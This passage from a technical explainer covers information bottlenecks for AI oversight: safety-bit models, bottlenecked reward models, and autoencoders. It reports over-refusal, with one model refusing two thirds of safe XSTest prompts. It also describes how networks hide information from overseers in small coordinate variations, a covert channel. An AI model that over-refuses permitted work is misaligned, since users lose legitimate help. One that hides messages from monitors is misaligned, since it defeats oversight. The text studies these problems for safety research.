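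Such a description can differ from the rate. Suppose two independent features a and b are each 1 in 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Describing them takes 0.16 bits on average. The exact rate of the code (a+b, a−b) is the same, but describing its two numbers separately takes 0.30 bits, because both are nonzero when exactly one feature is active. A description that treats each coordinate separately therefore favours the unmixed code.

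The difference between the two figures is the total correlation, which has the same value for Gaussian factors and a rotated mixture of them. Rare features are far from Gaussian, and a sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add up directions, so the network cannot first reshape the features to make the mixing undetectable. However, this advantage depends on the features occurring separately, because merging two features that always appear together gives a shorter description.

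A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't label them, so the labels still have to come from elsewhere. *SAFER* (2025) trains one on a reward model that has no bottleneck and picks out the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o, which learned from human writing, then rates how relevant each feature is to safety, and only those with the top rating count as safety features.

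### A safety bit inside a language model

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) chose what a coordinate should represent before building it. They inserted a discrete bottleneck between the lower and upper halves of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters. One bit, s, records whether the prompt is safe. Other, unlabelled bits, u, are meant to carry the content needed for an answer.

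In the first stage of training, an added encoder learns to set the safety bit from 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts, while a penalty pushes the other bits towards chance. In the second stage, the network's upper half learns to respond according to the safety bit. Each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears twice, once with s = 1 and a helpful answer and once with s = 0 and a stock refusal. Because the prompt is the same both times, only the bit determines which response the network should produce.

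Feng and colleagues tested the result on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Bit set by the encoder | 32.8 | 99.5 |
| Bit forced to "safe" | 95.2 | 39.0 |
| Bit forced to "unsafe" | 0.0 | 100 |

The encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out examples of its training data, but on XSTest the model refused two thirds of the safe prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The safe training prompts all came from one collection and the unsafe ones from another, so the encoder could do well by learning any difference between the two collections. An overseer who saw the bit at 0 would know that the safety check had caused the refusal and could override it,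 but could not tell from the bit that the word "kill" had triggered the check.

Across three collections of harmful questions and four ways of asking them, attacks on the bottleneck model succeeded 2.2% of the time on average, compared with 24.1% for the original model. The abstract's range of 0 to 0.7% leaves out the worst case, in which text added to the end of the prompt raised the success rate to 20.4%. The bottleneck model got worse at other tasks, with accuracy on school mathematics problems falling from 36.1% to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop partly to training data that contained no mathematics.

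Information about danger can reach the upper half without passing through the safety bit. The model draws the u bits at random when it answers, so they contain nothing about the prompt. It can still name the capital of France, and gives the same answer whatever the random bits are, so the content must take another path. One available path is through the lower half's hidden states, which enter the upper half directly as queries, the part of the attention mechanism that determines what to look up. These states could also carry the model's own classification of a prompt as safe or unsafe.

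With the bit forced to "safe", the model still refused 39% of unsafe prompts but only about 5% of safe ones, which suggests that its upper half could tell them apart without the bit. The bottleneck limits the information in the bit, but not in the rest of the model. A person who knows the bit's name can therefore predict a refusal when the bit is 0, but would often be wrong about unsafe prompts when it is 1.

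### What an overseer may need

A bottleneck trained on people's choices keeps whatever predicts those choices, which may not be what an overseer wants to know. Suppose people compare pairs of computer programs. In each pair, one program works better, one is longer and one has a security flaw. Each trait is equally likely to belong to either program, independently of the others. People choose the program that works better in three quarters of the comparisons and the longer one in the rest, and they never notice the flaw.

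Knowing which program works better provides 0.46 bits of information about the choice. Knowing which is longer adds another 0.14 bits, and also knowing which has the flaw adds nothing. A minimal sufficient representation therefore keeps length, the spurious cue, and omits the flaw. A heavier penalty would remove length before quality, because a bit used to encode length adds less to the prediction, and no value of β would make the representation include the flaw.

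Whether a bottleneck removes a spurious cue thus depends on why the cue predicts people's choices. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, presented at ICLR 2026, points out that people usually prefer detailed answers, which have more words. If people choose only for detail, length adds no predictive information to a code that already stores the detail, so the penalty can remove it. If people also favour length for its own sake, the reward model has to account for length to predict their choices.

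The objection has less force when the overseer is auditing the reward model itself. As long as the noise stays on, anything missing from the latent code cannot have affected the score. If a good enough decoder cannot recover the flaw from the latent code, the overseer learns that the score ignores security flaws. Someone deciding whether the program is safe to run needs other evidence.

Developers could add the overseer's questions to the training tasks, so that the network must answer "Which program has the flaw?" as well as predict the choice. By the same calculation as for leaked information in concept models, an ideal network keeps the answer whenever the weight on errors in answering this question exceeds β. This also holds for rare flaws, although the network then has fewer examples to learn from.

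The reply works only for questions that somebody has thought of and can answer. The people who compared the programs missed the flaw, so more careful reviewers would have to label it.

The Safe Transformer partly tests this reply, since its bit encodes the answer to a question an overseer might ask. The added task made the network keep an answer, but the answer was often wrong on new kinds of prompts. A network can learn spurious cues for a task added for oversight, just as it can for the original task.

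The forum post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* reports a second partial test. Its author audited ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs labelled for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Only one output predicted people's choices better than chance on a collection of everyday preference data, but 17 or 18 did on two more structured collections. The author concludes that whether the labels are accurate depends on the data used to check them as well as on the model.

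This audit measures something slightly different from the content test. An output labelled "safety" could measure safety perfectly and still fail to predict which of two harmless answers people preferred. ArmoRM also has no bottleneck penalty. A direct test would be to train two bottlenecked reward models, one with the overseer's question and one without, then try to recover the answer from both codes on kinds of input absent from training. The designers could also withhold one question entirely, to see whether training on the others keeps its answer recoverable.

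A designer can avoid part of the conflict by saving the language model's pre-bottleneck hidden state, which *InfoRM* computes anyway. An overseer could then train a new decoder on this state for each new question. But finding the flaw in the state would not show that the flaw had influenced the score, and the state is as hard to read as any other language model's.

### Answers with hidden messages

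Even a correct answer to an overseer's question can carry other information. Cunningham demonstrated this when proposing an agenda called Distilled Representations on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. An autoencoder was trained to compress strings of 2n binary digits into n coordinates. An extra loss term pushed each coordinate to match one of the first n digits, but nothing specified how to store the rest. The network stored the first half as intended and hid the second half in small variations around those values, much as the concept code m + q/2 hid the charge.

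Cunningham proposes fixing this by having several models share a code, assuming that the meanings people specified will match across models and hidden ones will differ. He trained eight autoencoders separately and froze their decoders. He then trained a new encoder to produce codes for a decoder chosen at random in each training batch. It quickly learned to send the first half of the digits but mostly failed to send the second half. The method still worked when he gave the preferred code for fewer than one example in 50.

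The new encoder's errors on the hidden half were mostly larger than if the decoders had guessed 0.5 for every digit, which Cunningham calls somewhat strange. Chance agreement among the decoders may explain this. If each of eight decoders reads a small upward shift as 1 or 0 at random, the larger group has about five decoders on average. An encoder that follows the majority then gets a digit right about 64% of the time. If the decoders always answer 0 or 1, their average squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing 0.5.

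The method removes information that the models store in different ways, rather than penalising the rate, so it fails if they all hide something in the same way. Cunningham acknowledges that separate models may converge on a code people do not understand, which an overseer would then mistake for a meaningful one. Networks trained on the same data with the same architecture seem especially likely to do this. He also reports that several configurations failed even on binary strings, and lists language models as a more distant goal. He hopes the approach could eventually stop a language model from hiding messages in reasoning that looks like ordinary prose. The preferred meanings would then come from the model's training text.
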